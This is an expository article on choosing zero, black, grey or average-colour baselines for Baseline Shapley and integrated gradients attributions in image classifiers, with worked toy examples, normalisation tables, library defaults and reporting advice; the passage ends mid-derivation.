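# Zero and average baselines for Shapley value attributions in image models

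## How Shapley values score the pixels of an image, and why they need a baseline

An image classifier gives a picture a score for each class it can recognise, such as "toucan" or "sneaker". An attribution method calculates how much each pixel, or patch of pixels, raised or lowered one of those scores. Many such methods use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a group's earnings among its members. The rule compares what the group earns with and without a given member, so applying it to an image requires the model's output with and without a given pixel. But a neural network needs a number at every position, so anyone computing Shapley values must fill the "absent" pixels with values from another image, called the baseline.

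For photographs, most people fill the gaps with one flat colour, commonly black or the average colour of the training images. The average colour is called the "zero baseline" because the usual preprocessing shifts it to the number 0, though some papers use "zero" for black. *FRInGe* (2026), a paper on a newer attribution method, describes the choice of baseline as a recurring practical problem, since two baselines can lead to qualitatively different explanations. Researchers still disagree about whether a flat average colour is a good filling.

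### The Shapley value

Lloyd Shapley published his rule in 1953. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, illustrate it with a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work that day. Write v(S) for the profit when the coalition S turns up. If employee i then joins, the profit changes by v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S). That change depends on who else is there: a second cashier adds little when the first is already at the till. The Shapley value is a weighted average of the change over every coalition that i could join:

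$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl(v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr)$$

Here N is the set of all n employees and |S| is the size of the coalition. If the employees arrive one at a time, there are n! possible orders. In |S|!(n − |S| − 1)! of them, the members of S arrive first, then i, then everybody else, so the fraction in the formula is the share of orders in which i arrives right after the members of S. The Shapley value of i is therefore the average rise in profit when i arrives, taken over all orders. Sampling algorithms use this form because they can draw orders at random.

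To apply the rule to a classifier, we treat the features of the image as the players and the score f(x) of one class on the image x as the payoff they earn together. Smaller coalitions are harder to score because a trained network has no rule for leaving out a pixel. In a game, as *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) points out, a participant is either in a coalition or out of it, and the rules fix the result in both cases. One could train a separate network for every coalition, each with only those pixels as input, but this would take a lot of computation, and Chen and colleagues object that the result would hardly explain the original network.

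### Filling in the absent pixels

The simplest way out is to take the missing values from a second image, the baseline x′:

$$v(S)=f\bigl(x_S;\,x'_{N\setminus S}\bigr)$$

For a set S of pixels, v(S) is the model's class score f when the pixels in S keep their values from the real image x and all the others take their values from the baseline x′. If the baseline is black and S is the left half of a photograph, then v(S) is the class score for that photograph with its right half blacked out. When S contains every pixel, v(S) is f(x), and when S is empty, it is f(x′). *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020) calls the Shapley value of this game Baseline Shapley. Other versions fill in the missing pixels in many different ways and average the outputs. For instance, Shapley values based on conditional expectations use values that are likely given the visible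 pixels.

Attribution is hard to do without some kind of comparison. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, argue that when people blame an outcome on a cause, they compare it, at least implicitly, with what would have happened without that cause. For a network, the baseline represents the absence of the cause. They recommend a baseline for which the model's output is near zero, and propose the black image for object recognition.

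Baseline Shapley has four properties that its advocates cite in its favour, and it has them whatever the baseline:

- Completeness: the attributions add up to f(x) − f(x′). Along any single order of adding features, the output climbs or falls in steps from f(x′) to f(x), and the steps must sum to the whole distance. If the baseline scores near zero, the attributions split up the output itself.
- Dummy: a feature that the model does not use gets an attribution of zero.
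- Linearity: if a model is the average of two others, its attributions are the average of theirs. The same goes for any other weighted sum.
- Symmetry: two features get equal attributions if swapping them never changes the output and they have equal values both in the image and in the baseline.

The last condition matters for images. Suppose a model treats two pixels alike and they have the same colour in the photograph. A flat baseline gives them the same stand-in value, so symmetry guarantees them equal scores. If the baseline varies from place to place, as random noise does, symmetry no longer guarantees equal scores.

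### Three patches and three baselines

A toy model shows how much Shapley values can depend on the baseline. Its input is an image of three grey-scale patches, where −2 is black, 0 is average brightness and 2 is white. The first patch is white (x₁ = 2), the second is black (x₂ = −2) and the third is average (x₃ = 0). The model is a crude edge detector, f = max(0, x₁ − x₂). Its output is positive when the first patch is brighter than the second, and it ignores the third. For this image, the output is 4.

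The average baseline is (0, 0, 0), where the output is 0. Suppose the patches are restored in the order 1, 2, 3. Restoring patch 1 gives (2, 0, 0) and an output of 2, so patch 1 is credited with 2. Restoring patch 2 gives (2, −2, 0) and an output of 4, so patch 2 is also credited with 2. Restoring patch 3 changes nothing. If patch 2 is restored first, the image is (0, −2, 0) and the output is 2, and restoring patch 1 then raises the output to 4. Patch 3 has no effect whenever it is restored, so each patch gets the same credit in all six orders, and the attributions are 2, 2 and 0.

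The calculation for the other two baselines follows the same steps with different starting values. The middle columns of the table give the model's output when the named patches come from the image and the rest come from the baseline.

| Baseline | None | Patch 1 only | Patch 2 only | Patches 1 and 2 | Attributions of patches 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2, 2, 0 |
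| Black (−2, −2, −2) | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4, 0, 0 |
| White (2, 2, 2) | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0, 4, 0 |

With the black baseline, the dark patch gets a score of zero, because its real value equals its baseline value and restoring it doesn't change the image. With the white baseline, the bright patch gets zero for the same reason. Although the model, the image and the formula are the same in both cases, someone who saw only the black-baseline scores would conclude that the model looks for a bright patch on the left and ignores what lies next to it, while someone who saw only the white-baseline scores would conclude the opposite.

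The usual checks don't distinguish between the three baselines here. The model outputs 0 on all of them, so all three pass the test of Sundararajan, Taly and Yan. In each row the attributions sum to 4, as completeness requires, and the unused third patch gets 0. The average baseline's result looks sensible because it splits the credit between the two sides of the edge, but that depends on which patches the model compares. If the model compared the first patch with the third, f = max(0, x₁ − x₃), the average baseline would give patch 1 all the credit, because patch 3 already has the average brightness.

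### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced integrated gradients, a relative of Baseline Shapley, in 2017. Most writing on baselines for images concerns this method, and a July 2026 survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, still ranks it as the most widely used of the methods that add up gradients along a path. A gradient measures how fast the output score changes as each feature alone changes slightly.

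The slope of the model's output at the image itself can understate a feature's importance. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan give a model with one feature whose output rises from 0 to 1 as the feature goes from 0 to 1, and then stays flat. At an input of 2 the slope is zero, so a method that used only that slope would give the feature no credit, even though the feature raised the output from 0 to 1. Large classifiers behave similarly. When Sturmfels and his co-authors faded a photograph in from the baseline, the score of the correct class rose sharply at first and then barely changed.

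Integrated gradients therefore collects slopes along the whole fade:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\bigl(x'+\alpha\,(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The input is the baseline at α = 0, the real image at α = 1, and a blend of the two in between. The integral averages the slope for feature i over all the blends, and the factor in front multiplies that average by the feature's change from baseline to image. In the one-feature model, the slope is 1 for the first half of the fade and 0 for the second, so the average is ½. The feature changes by 2, so its attribution is 1, the full change in the model's output. In practice, a sum over a few dozen or a few hundred blends replaces the integral. By completeness, the attributions should add up to f(x) − f(x′), so a large discrepancy means the sum needs more steps.

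Integrated gradients also has the four properties above, and it depends just as heavily on the baseline. For the three patches, it gives the same scores as the table with all three baselines.

Baseline Shapley and integrated gradients give different attributions when features interact in more complex ways. Sundararajan and Najmi use the function f = (x₁ + x₂)³ at the point (5, 1), where the output is 6³ = 216, with a baseline of (0, 0). Baseline Shapley averages over the two orders in which the features can change. If x₁ changes first, the output rises to 125 and then to 216, so x₁ gets 125 and x₂ gets 91. If x₂ changes first, the output rises to 1 and then to 216, so x₂ gets 1 and x₁ gets 215. The averages are 170 for x₁ and 46 for x₂. Integrated gradients changes both features together. The slope is always the same for both because the function depends only on their sum, so the credit is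 proportional to the distance each feature moves. That ratio is 5 to 1, which gives 180 to x₁ and 36 to x₂.

Sundararajan and Najmi also explain how integrated gradients can be derived from Baseline Shapley. They divide each feature's change from its baseline value to its input value into m equal steps, treat each step as a separate player, and compute the Shapley value of this larger game. With m = 1, the result is Baseline Shapley. As m grows, a random order mixes the steps of all the features more evenly, so the features advance nearly in parallel, and for a smooth function the result approaches integrated gradients. In the cubic example, the attributions are 175 and 41 with two steps per feature, 179 and 37 with ten, and 180 and 36 in the limit. Economists call this limit the Aumann–Shapley method of sharing costs.

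The two methods take different routes from the baseline to the image, so they run the network on different pictures. Integrated gradients with a black baseline uses darker versions of the photograph. Baseline Shapley uses copies of the photograph with scattered pixels blacked out, which Sundararajan and Najmi consider less realistic. The 2017 paper had already speculated that such mixtures might produce spurious attributions because they are unlike anything in the training data.

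### What the uniqueness results settle

Infinitely many attribution methods satisfy completeness, dummy, linearity and symmetry when features vary continuously, so Sundararajan and Najmi add further properties to distinguish Baseline Shapley from integrated gradients.

Both methods satisfy one of these, affine scale invariance, which requires that a change of units, such as from Celsius to Fahrenheit, not change the attributions. Normalising an image (subtracting the mean colour and dividing by the standard deviation) is also a change of units. The scores therefore depend on the baseline's colour, and an average-grey baseline yields the same scores whether the computer stores that grey as 0 or as some positive intensity.

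Baseline Shapley and integrated gradients differ in two properties, demand monotonicity and proportionality. Demand monotonicity means that if the model's output never falls when a feature rises, raising that feature in the image never lowers its attribution. Proportionality means that if the model depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero, the attributions are proportional to the features' values. For example, features with values of 5 and 1 could receive attributions of 180 and 36. Sundararajan and Najmi state that Baseline Shapley is the only method that satisfies linearity, dummy, symmetry, scale invariance and demand monotonicity, and that integrated gradients is the only one if proportionality replaces demand monotonicity.

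Their proof has a gap. It rewrites every attribution problem as the difference of two cost-sharing problems, in which costs only rise with demand and nobody's share is negative, and then applies older theorems about cost sharing. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions to Internal Neuron Attributions* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) found methods that satisfy linearity and scale invariance but assign negative shares on such problems, so the older theorems do not apply. It repaired the result for integrated gradients by also requiring that no feature get a negative score if moving features from the baseline towards the image never lowers the output. *Monte Carlo Multi-Feature Baseline Shapley (MMBS)* (Schut, van Liere and van Leeuwen, 2026) proved that Baseline Shapley meets this requirement too, but left its uniqueness for neural networks in general to future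 work.

Even a rigorous theorem would not settle whether to prefer baseline Shapley or integrated gradients. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) favour integrated gradients for functions such as x₁¹⁰⁰ · x₂, with both features at 2 and a baseline of 0. Baseline Shapley splits the credit equally, whereas integrated gradients gives x₁ a hundred times as much as x₂, in line with the powers. But they think a single best method is unlikely to exist, because economists have proved that no cost-sharing rule has every desirable property.

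The theorems are even less useful for choosing a baseline, because they take x′ as given. All three sets of scores for the three patches come from the same "unique" method.

### What it costs to compute

Three patches have 8 coalitions, each of which needs one run of the model, and every further feature doubles the number. A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, a standard size for classifiers, has 150,528 colour values. If each value is a feature, the number of coalitions has more than 45,000 digits. A better algorithm is unlikely to make the exact calculation practical. *Verified SHAP* (2026), a paper on guaranteed bounds for neural networks' Shapley values, cites a proof that computing them exactly is #P-hard, which computer scientists regard as even harder than NP-hard. Some versions of the Shapley value are easier to compute than others, but in *On the Computational Tractability of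 the (Many) Shapley Values*, Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025) proved hardness results for several kinds of neural network that hold even for Baseline Shapley, the simplest version.

Grouping pixels reduces the number of coalitions. If the features are the 16 blocks of a 4 × 4 grid, there are only 65,536 coalitions, and a computer can evaluate them all. The resulting map is coarse, with one score per block, and a block's score need not equal the sum of the scores its pixels would get separately. In the cubic example, the first feature scores 170 as one player, but its two halves score 175 in total when the second feature is also split. A finer grid of 16 × 16-pixel patches, which many vision transformers use as input units, gives 196 features for a 224 × 224 photograph, again far too many for an exact calculation.

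The other remedy is to average over a random sample of the n! orders. The estimate is right on average, and it satisfies completeness exactly because every order does. But each order takes n + 1 runs of the model, one on the baseline and one after each feature is added. That is 197 runs per order for the patches and 150,529 for the individual colour values.

Schut and co-authors use gradients to reduce this computation. Their method shuffles the colour values into a random order, as plain sampling does, and then divides the list into a few groups, 8 in their main experiments. Starting from the baseline, it fades in the first group's values together and scores them by integrated gradients while all other values stay fixed. It repeats this for each group in turn until the image is complete, then averages the scores over many random orders. The method is the same as Baseline Shapley when each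 group has one value, and the same as integrated gradients when one group holds them all. To save more time, the method estimates each integral from the gradient at one random point along the fade. One gradient calculation gives the slopes for all 18,816 values in a group, so each order takes 8 gradient calculations. With this shortcut, completeness and symmetry hold only on average over the random draws, not for every finished map.

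They could properly test how close this comes to Baseline Shapley only on small images, because a good enough reference would have taken too long to compute for full-size photographs. For 40 pictures from Fashion MNIST, a set of 28 × 28-pixel images of clothing, they ran 10,000 orders of plain sampling as a reference and measured the squared error against it, on a scale where 0 is perfect agreement and 1 is the score of a blank map. With 8 or more groups, the error after 10,000 orders was very close to 0. With one group, which amounts to integrated gradients, it stayed above 1.1. On this network, the integrated gradients map was therefore further from the Baseline Shapley map than a blank map would have been, so findings about baselines for one method need not hold for the other. Comparisons with shorter runs on full-size photographs gave similar results.

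The 8-step method is much faster than plain sampling. On a single graphics card, one order for ResNet50, a widely used convolutional network, took about 696 seconds with plain sampling and 0.23 seconds with the 8-step method, using photographs of 224 × 224 pixels. For a vision transformer with larger images, the times were 6,064 seconds and 0.28 seconds. Schut and his co-authors average over 1,024 orders per image, which at the ResNet50 rates takes about four minutes with the 8-step method and would take more than eight days with plain sampling. They knew of only two earlier attempts to use Baseline Shapley on images, one limited to very small pictures and the other to 10 samples, so the older evidence on image baselines comes mostly from integrated gradients.

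## What "all zeros" and "average" mean for an image

An "all-zeros" baseline may fill the absent pixels with black or with mid grey, depending on whether the zeros are inserted before or after normalisation. The word "mean" is even vaguer, because it can refer to at least four different averages.

### Zero before and after normalisation

An image file stores each pixel as three intensities, for red, green and blue. Software usually rescales them to run from 0 to 1 and then normalises each colour channel c with that channel's mean μ and standard deviation σ:

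$$z_c=\frac{p_c-\mu_c}{\sigma_c}$$

Here p is the intensity and z is the number that enters the network. Many classifiers are pretrained on ImageNet, for which the usual means are 0.485, 0.456 and 0.406 for red, green and blue, and the standard deviations are 0.229, 0.224 and 0.225. A black pixel has p = 0, so its red value becomes z = (0 − 0.485)/0.229, or about −2.12.

| Uniform image | Intensities (0 to 1) | Colour on screen (0 to 255) | Values that enter the network |
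|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | −2.12, −2.04, −1.80 |
| Zero baseline | 0.485, 0.456, 0.406 | 124, 116, 104 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Half grey | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 128, 128, 128 | 0.07, 0.20, 0.42 |
| White | 1, 1, 1 | 255, 255, 255 | 2.25, 2.43, 2.64 |

The zero baseline is a mid grey with a faint brown tint. Schut and colleagues call a baseline of zeros before normalisation "Black" and a baseline of zeros after normalisation "Zero".

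Confusing black with the zero baseline changes the scores considerably. In integrated gradients, an attribution is an average slope multiplied by the feature's change from baseline to image. For a dark pixel with a red intensity of 0.1, the red value rises by 0.1/0.229, or 0.44, from black but falls by 1.68 from the zero baseline. The second change is almost four times as large and has the opposite sign. The slopes also differ, because the fade from baseline to image passes through different pictures.

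An all-zero input after normalisation is the average colour only if the means subtracted are those of the dataset being used. Some vision transformers use 0.5 for every mean and standard deviation, which makes zero mid-grey regardless of the training images. If a network takes intensities from 0 to 1 without normalisation, zero is black. Researchers who retrain an ImageNet network on X-rays often keep the ImageNet constants. Their zero baseline is then the average colour of ImageNet photographs, which has a brown tint that no X-ray contains.

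For MNIST, a set of small images of white handwritten digits on black, the distinction nearly disappears. The usual normalisation constants are a mean of 0.1307 and a standard deviation of 0.3081. Zero after normalisation therefore displays as 33 on the 0 to 255 scale, close to black, while true black is normalised to −0.42.

### Four kinds of average

Suppose there are M training images with J pixel positions each, and write p with the subscripts m, j and c for the intensity of channel c at position j in image m. Two averages over the training set are in common use:

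$$\mu_c=\frac{1}{MJ}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{j=1}^{J}p_{m,j,c}\qquad\qquad \mu_{j,c}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}p_{m,j,c}$$

The formula on the left gives the average baseline. It averages over all positions to get a single colour, which fills the whole picture. The formula on the right gives the mean image, in which every position has its own average.

For most other kinds of data, only the right-hand formula makes sense. A bank's records may list each customer's age and income, and an average of years and dollars would be meaningless. *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs* (2020), which deals with simple fully connected networks, describes a vector of zeros as standard practice and notes that it equals the average baseline when the features are standardised. Standardising subtracts each feature's own mean, so the zero vector is the counterpart of the mean image. Image software instead subtracts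 one mean per channel, which is possible because every position records the same quantity, light intensity. Zero is therefore also an average for images, but it is the channel's mean over all positions rather than the mean image.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists the "population mean" among the common references and defines it as the expected value of the input. Applied literally to images, that definition gives the mean image rather than a flat colour.

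The other two averages come from the image being explained. Researchers can fill every absent patch with the average colour of the whole image, or fill each one with its own average colour.

| Stand-in | Pixels that enter the average | Numbers needed for a 224 × 224 photograph | What remains of the explained image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average baseline | All positions in all training images | 3 | Nothing |
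| Mean image | One position in all training images | 150,528 | Nothing, though any layout that the training images share is visible |
| The image's own mean colour | All positions in the explained image | 3 | Its overall colour and brightness |
| Means of 16 × 16 patches | One patch of the explained image | 588 | Its overall colour and coarse layout |

Whatever remains in the baseline gets no credit, because the attributions add up to f(x) − f(x′). For example, suppose an image has three grey-scale patches with normalised values of 2, 0 and 1, and a model outputs their average brightness, which is 1. With the average baseline (0, 0, 0), the attributions are 2/3, 0 and 1/3, which sum to 1. The image's own mean is also 1, so the own-mean baseline is (1, 1, 1), where the model also outputs 1. The attributions are now 1/3, −1/3 and 0, which sum to 0. The own-mean baseline keeps the image's average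 brightness, the only thing this model's output depends on, so the attributions can't show it. Similarly, a classifier that recognises a snowfield partly by its whiteness would get an own-mean baseline that is already pale.

The own-mean baseline is better suited to a model that responds to contrast. For the edge detector of the previous section, f = max(0, x₁ − x₂), the output on this image is 2. The average baseline attributes the full 2 to the first patch, while the own-mean baseline attributes 1 to each patch.

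Replacing each patch with its mean color keeps much more of the image. With 16 × 16 patches, a 224 × 224 photograph becomes a mosaic of 196 flat tiles, and a person can often guess its subject. If the classifier can also recognize the subject, its output for that class is already high on the baseline. The Shapley values then have a small sum, because they add up to the difference between the outputs on the original image and the baseline.

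Some researchers replace missing pixels with the average of the pixels around them, which amounts to a local blur. The method is still Baseline Shapley if they compute the average from the full photograph, because the replacement values are then fixed. If they average only the pixels present in the current coalition, the replacement values change from one coalition to the next, so there is no single baseline image.

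### When the average colour and the mean image coincide

The mean image of a large, varied collection of photographs is almost a flat colour, because subjects vary so much in colour and position. The faint shading that remains arises because photographers tend to put bright sky at the top and the subject near the middle. Hardly any of it is due to chance. With 1.28 million images and a standard deviation of about 0.225, the standard error of the average at one position is 0.225/√1,280,000, or 0.0002, which is a twentieth of one step on the scale from 0 to 255.

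Early image networks therefore used one average or the other, with little consequence. AlexNet (2012) subtracts a separate mean at each position, so an all-zeros input is the mean image. The VGG networks (2014) subtract one mean per channel, so an all-zeros input is a uniform image of the average colour.

Because MNIST digits are centred, their mean image differs from a flat average colour. Each digit is scaled to fit a box of 20 × 20 pixels and centred in a frame of 28 × 28, so almost all the white ink lies in about half of the frame. If the average brightness is 0.13 over all 784 pixels, it is roughly 0.26 over the middle 400 and close to 0 outside them, which makes the mean image a pale smudge on black. A flat average colour makes the corners brighter than they are in practically any real digit, so a corner pixel can receive a score for being black even though it is black in every image.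 With the mean image as the baseline, replacing that pixel doesn't change its value, so its attribution is zero.

Aligned portraits share a layout, as do chest X-rays, so the mean of many portraits looks like a blurred face and the mean of many X-rays shows a ribcage with two dark lungs. A face detector may well give the blurred face a high score. If it does, attributions that use this mean as the baseline explain only how the input face differs from a typical one. A flat colour baseline contains no face, so the attributions also cover what all faces have in common.

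### What the software fills in

Many published attributions use a library's default baseline. Captum, an attribution library for the PyTorch framework, replaces absent features with 0 in both of its permutation-based Shapley methods unless the user supplies a baseline. Its documentation gives the same default for *kernel shap*, which estimates Shapley values by fitting a simpler model. Captum puts this 0 into whatever array the user passes to the model, so it represents the average colour if the user normalised the photograph beforehand, but black if the network normalises the photograph in its first layer. Two people can therefore run the same command on the same photograph with the same trained weights and get attributions for different baselines.

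Captum's Shapley methods also treat every colour value as a separate feature by default, so a coalition can contain a pixel's red value without its green and blue values. If only the red value of a white pixel is restored, the pixel turns salmon pink on the zero baseline (255, 116, 104) and pure red on a black one (255, 0, 0). Neither colour is in the photograph or the baseline. A user can avoid this with a feature mask that groups the three values of a pixel, or all the values of a patch, so they enter the coalition together.

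*Captum* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2021), the paper that introduced the library, lists black images, white images and the average of the two as common baselines for image classification, and leaves it to the user to choose carefully. The average of black and white is the half grey in the first table. It looks much like the zero baseline, but their blue values differ by 0.42 standard deviations.

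SHAP, a widely used Python package for Shapley values, has no default colour for images. Users must give its image masker an array of values, or choose blurring or one of two inpainting algorithms, which fill a hole by continuing the surrounding picture into it. An example in SHAP's documentation uses inpainting. Users who want a flat colour must give it in the units the model function expects, so here too an array of zeros may be black or grey.

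The baseline is less clear for LIME, an older method that hides segments of an image and fits a simple linear model to the resulting outputs. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes LIME as using mean pixel values, which are grey for most sets of natural images, and integrated gradients as using black. But LIME's own Python package fills each hidden segment with that segment's average colour unless the user chooses a colour, so the fully hidden image is a mosaic of the original rather than a grey rectangle.

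The benchmarking library attribench has a masker that replaces masked pixels with a constant, which is 0 by default. Another masker replaces them with the image's own average, computed separately for each channel.

### What published studies use

Before Shapley values were common for images, Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus published occlusion tests in 2014. They slid a grey square across photographs and recorded how the classifier's output changed with the square's position. Grey is still a standard choice for filling occluded regions.

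In 2026, Schut and colleagues used the zero baseline for the main comparison between their Baseline Shapley approximation and integrated gradients. They normalised the inputs, so absent pixels, which are set to zero, have the average colour.

Singhvi, Erkelens and colleagues (2024), in *Knowing Your Nonlinearities*, studied interactions between features in vision transformers for MNIST and for CIFAR-100, a set of small colour photographs. An interaction is the difference between the joint effect of two features and the sum of their separate effects. For the reference, they chose the mean of each colour channel over "zero", by which they mean black. A black pixel changes nothing in an MNIST background, which is already black, but in a CIFAR-100 photograph it can look like part of an animal. In one photograph of a skunk, replacing either of two pixels with black changes the prediction to "mouse",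 and replacing both changes it back to "skunk". Singhvi and colleagues suspect that the model treats a single black pixel in the fur as an eye.

Black and the channel mean gave similar results overall in their experiments. They preferred the mean because it behaves more consistently across datasets and is less likely to be an outlier. They rejected blurring because the filled-in values would depend on the neighbouring pixels. Their term "channel-wise mean" could refer to the average of either the training set or a single image.

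*ShapBPT* (Rashid, Amparore and colleagues, 2026) presents a recent Shapley method for images. For its experiment with ResNet50 on ImageNet photographs, the main text describes the replacement value only as "uniform gray", which could mean half grey, the average colour or some other shade. The code is published, but readers should not need it to learn the colour.

*OperatorSHAP* (Stiller, Czaja and colleagues, 2026) is more explicit. It explains networks that predict physical processes, such as the spread of heat or the flow of a fluid, from maps of a physical quantity. The default baseline is zero. For two of the problems, the paper also tries the per-sample mean, which is equivalent to an image's own mean colour. When everything is masked, this mean preserves the total amount of the quantity, whereas zero removes it. For data on irregular meshes, the paper uses averages over the training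 set, either one value for the whole map (like the average colour) or one for each node (like the mean image). When the values in a map average out to nearly zero, as in the heat problem, the per-sample mean and the zero baseline are almost the same.

In other problems, the choice of baseline matters a great deal. One network predicts fluid flow through porous ground from a map of its permeability. Masking a cell with zero blocks the flow, while masking it with the mean lets fluid through. The median correlation between the reference attributions for the two baselines was −0.24 on this problem and −0.02 on another. Black pixels do not block anything in a photograph, so these numbers do not apply to image classifiers. Stiller and colleagues' first guideline, to report the baseline together with the attribution, does apply, because changing the baseline changes what the attribution measures.

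### What an author has to report

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* makes the same demand of attribution studies in general and proposes a ten-item checklist for them. For a flat or average baseline in an image model, a reader who wants to repeat the calculation needs to know:

- the baseline's value in each channel, and whether it applies before or after normalisation
- the normalisation constants, and whether the network applies them itself
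- for an average, which images and positions went into it, and whether the author cropped or resized the images first
- whether a feature is a colour value, a pixel or a patch
- which output the attributions divide (a probability or the raw score behind it), and its value on the baseline
- the library and its version, if the baseline is a default.

Rounding the ImageNet average to the whole numbers 124, 116 and 104 makes little difference, because every channel is still within 0.01 of zero after normalisation.

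A description of the baseline can be short. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) resolves the main ambiguity by explaining in a parenthesis that zero is the mean of the data after rescaling, and it describes its other baseline as every feature at its minimum. For a standard ImageNet classifier, two sentences would describe the baseline and the features: "Absent features take the value 0 after normalisation, which is the colour (0.485, 0.456, 0.406) on a scale from 0 to 1. Each of the 150,528 colour values is a separate feature."

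## The case for a single neutral colour

Six arguments support using a flat colour to stand in for missing pixels, all of them better than the fact that it is easy to describe. Some come from the attribution literature, and others are short inferences from published remarks or from how image networks work. Most favour the average colour over black, although Sundararajan, Taly and Yan made the best-known one for black.

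### Every pixel measures the same thing

Chen and colleagues include an "average across features" among their baselines and say in a footnote that it is most natural for image data. They don't explain why, though the reason isn't hard to find. Neither of the two works they cite there argues for it. *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (2017) offers an average colour as one of three "obvious proxies" for deleting part of a picture, along with noise and blurring, but uses blurring for most of its own results. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* mostly criticises single-colour baselines.

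An average across features isn't well defined when the features have no shared unit, because the result depends on the units chosen for each. For example, if a patient is 50 years old and has a mean blood pressure of 90 mmHg, the average of the two numbers is 70. If the clinic records pressure in kilopascals, the same reading is 12 and the average is 31. As a blood pressure, 70 mmHg is at the low end of normal, while 31 kPa is about 233 mmHg, far above the level of a medical emergency.

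Pixel values share a unit, so switching from a 0–255 scale to a 0–1 scale divides them all by 255, and their average still displays as the same colour.

For a single average to be a suitable replacement for every feature, the features must share a unit and the average must be an unremarkable value for each of them. A table might list each person's height at age 5 and at age 40, both in centimetres. If the typical values are 110 and 170, the average is 140, which is very tall for a small child and very short for an adult. In a varied collection of photographs, the average is unremarkable at every position because light and dark things turn up almost anywhere in the frame, so intensities have a similar distribution throughout. In centred digits and aligned X-rays, the distribution varies with position.

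A flat colour has a further advantage if a model responds to an object in the same way wherever it appears. Moving the picture ten pixels to the right then moves the attributions by the same amount, apart from effects at the edges, because the baseline is the same everywhere. A baseline that varies with position doesn't guarantee this.

In tabular data, even zero can be a poor baseline. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* describes a hypothetical health model that has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. A baseline of zero is meant to represent unknown blood sugar, but a real blood sugar of zero would be fatal. If a patient's reading really were zero, blood sugar would receive zero attribution, even though it would be the reason the model predicted danger.

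Chen and colleagues show that attributions with a zero baseline can also depend on an arbitrary choice of coding. In their linear model, being male lowers the prediction by 10. With a zero baseline, the attribution for a man's sex is 0 if men are coded as 0, and −10 if they are coded as 1. Using the feature's average as the baseline gives −5 under both codes, but that average is halfway between male and female, a value nobody in the data has.

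Zero works as a baseline in tabular data where it means that something is absent. In *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) predict someone's capital in ten years as 1.05 times one investment plus 10 times another. If the investments are $100,000 and $1,000, a zero baseline gives attributions of $105,000 and $10,000. The baseline describes a person who invested nothing, which is an ordinary case.

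Text has no counterpart to the average colour. Language models store words and word fragments as code numbers, and the average of two code numbers belongs to an unrelated word. *Shapley Value Attribution in Chain of Thought* measures how strongly the numbers in a language model's written reasoning depend on earlier ones. It replaces absent numbers with underscores and notes that this takes the model out of its usual distribution. Sundararajan and colleagues replace a word's embedding, the list of values that represents it inside the model, with zeros. They admit that this is not a valid input, but argue that it works because training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings.

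The choice is harder still for activations, the values that pass between a network's layers. *Interpretability*, a post by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, considers both zero and the dataset average as baselines for integrated gradients between layers. The average makes attributions in successive layers inconsistent, because a layer's average activation often differs from its activation when the previous layer is at its average. Zero can cause the same problem, because the sigmoid, a common activation function, turns an input of 0 into 0.5. Apollo Research says it doesn't yet have a principled way to choose. Averaging across neurons would not help, because researchers can describe the same activations in many coordinate systems, each with a different average, whereas in images the pixels provide the coordinates.

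### A flat image contains no object

Sundararajan and colleagues advise developers to check that the baseline scores near zero, but some bad baselines would also pass this check. Someone could imperceptibly alter a photograph of a microscope so that the network's score for "elephant" is zero. Using that picture as the baseline for a photograph of an elephant could produce attributions that reflect the tampering as well as the elephant. Sundararajan and colleagues therefore also want the baseline to convey a "complete absence of signal", so that the attributions reflect only the photograph being explained. They think black meets this condition because it shows no objects, is a valid input, and matches people's intuitive idea of no signal. They grant that random noise also shows no objects, but expect black to give cleaner pictures of edges. They used a black baseline for ImageNet photographs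 and for a network that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina.

Nearly all of this also applies to grey. A uniform grey image shows no object, has no edges and is a valid input. The only argument specific to black is the intuition that darkness means no signal, which is weak for photographs because black regions are usually part of the scene, such as a tyre, a cat or a shadow. Researchers can run the score check on both colours for any model, although they disagree about whether a near-zero score is enough. The check is easier to pass with many classes. A model that splits its probability evenly between 1,000 classes gives each one 0.001, whereas with two classes the probabilities add up to 1, so no baseline can score near zero for both.

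### The average is the closest single colour

Every replacement distorts the image, so a natural choice is the colour that distorts it least. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, which introduced SHAP, Lundberg and Lee (2017) mention that the mean is the best least-squares estimate for a set of data points. They use this fact to explain why a regression can recover Shapley values, but it also applies to baselines.

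Take one colour channel, and let p be its value at position j in training image m. There are M images with J positions each, and the channel has mean μ and variance σ² over all of them. If a constant b replaces every value, the mean squared change is

$$\frac{1}{MJ}\sum_{m,j}(p_{m,j}-b)^2=\sigma^2+(\mu-b)^2$$

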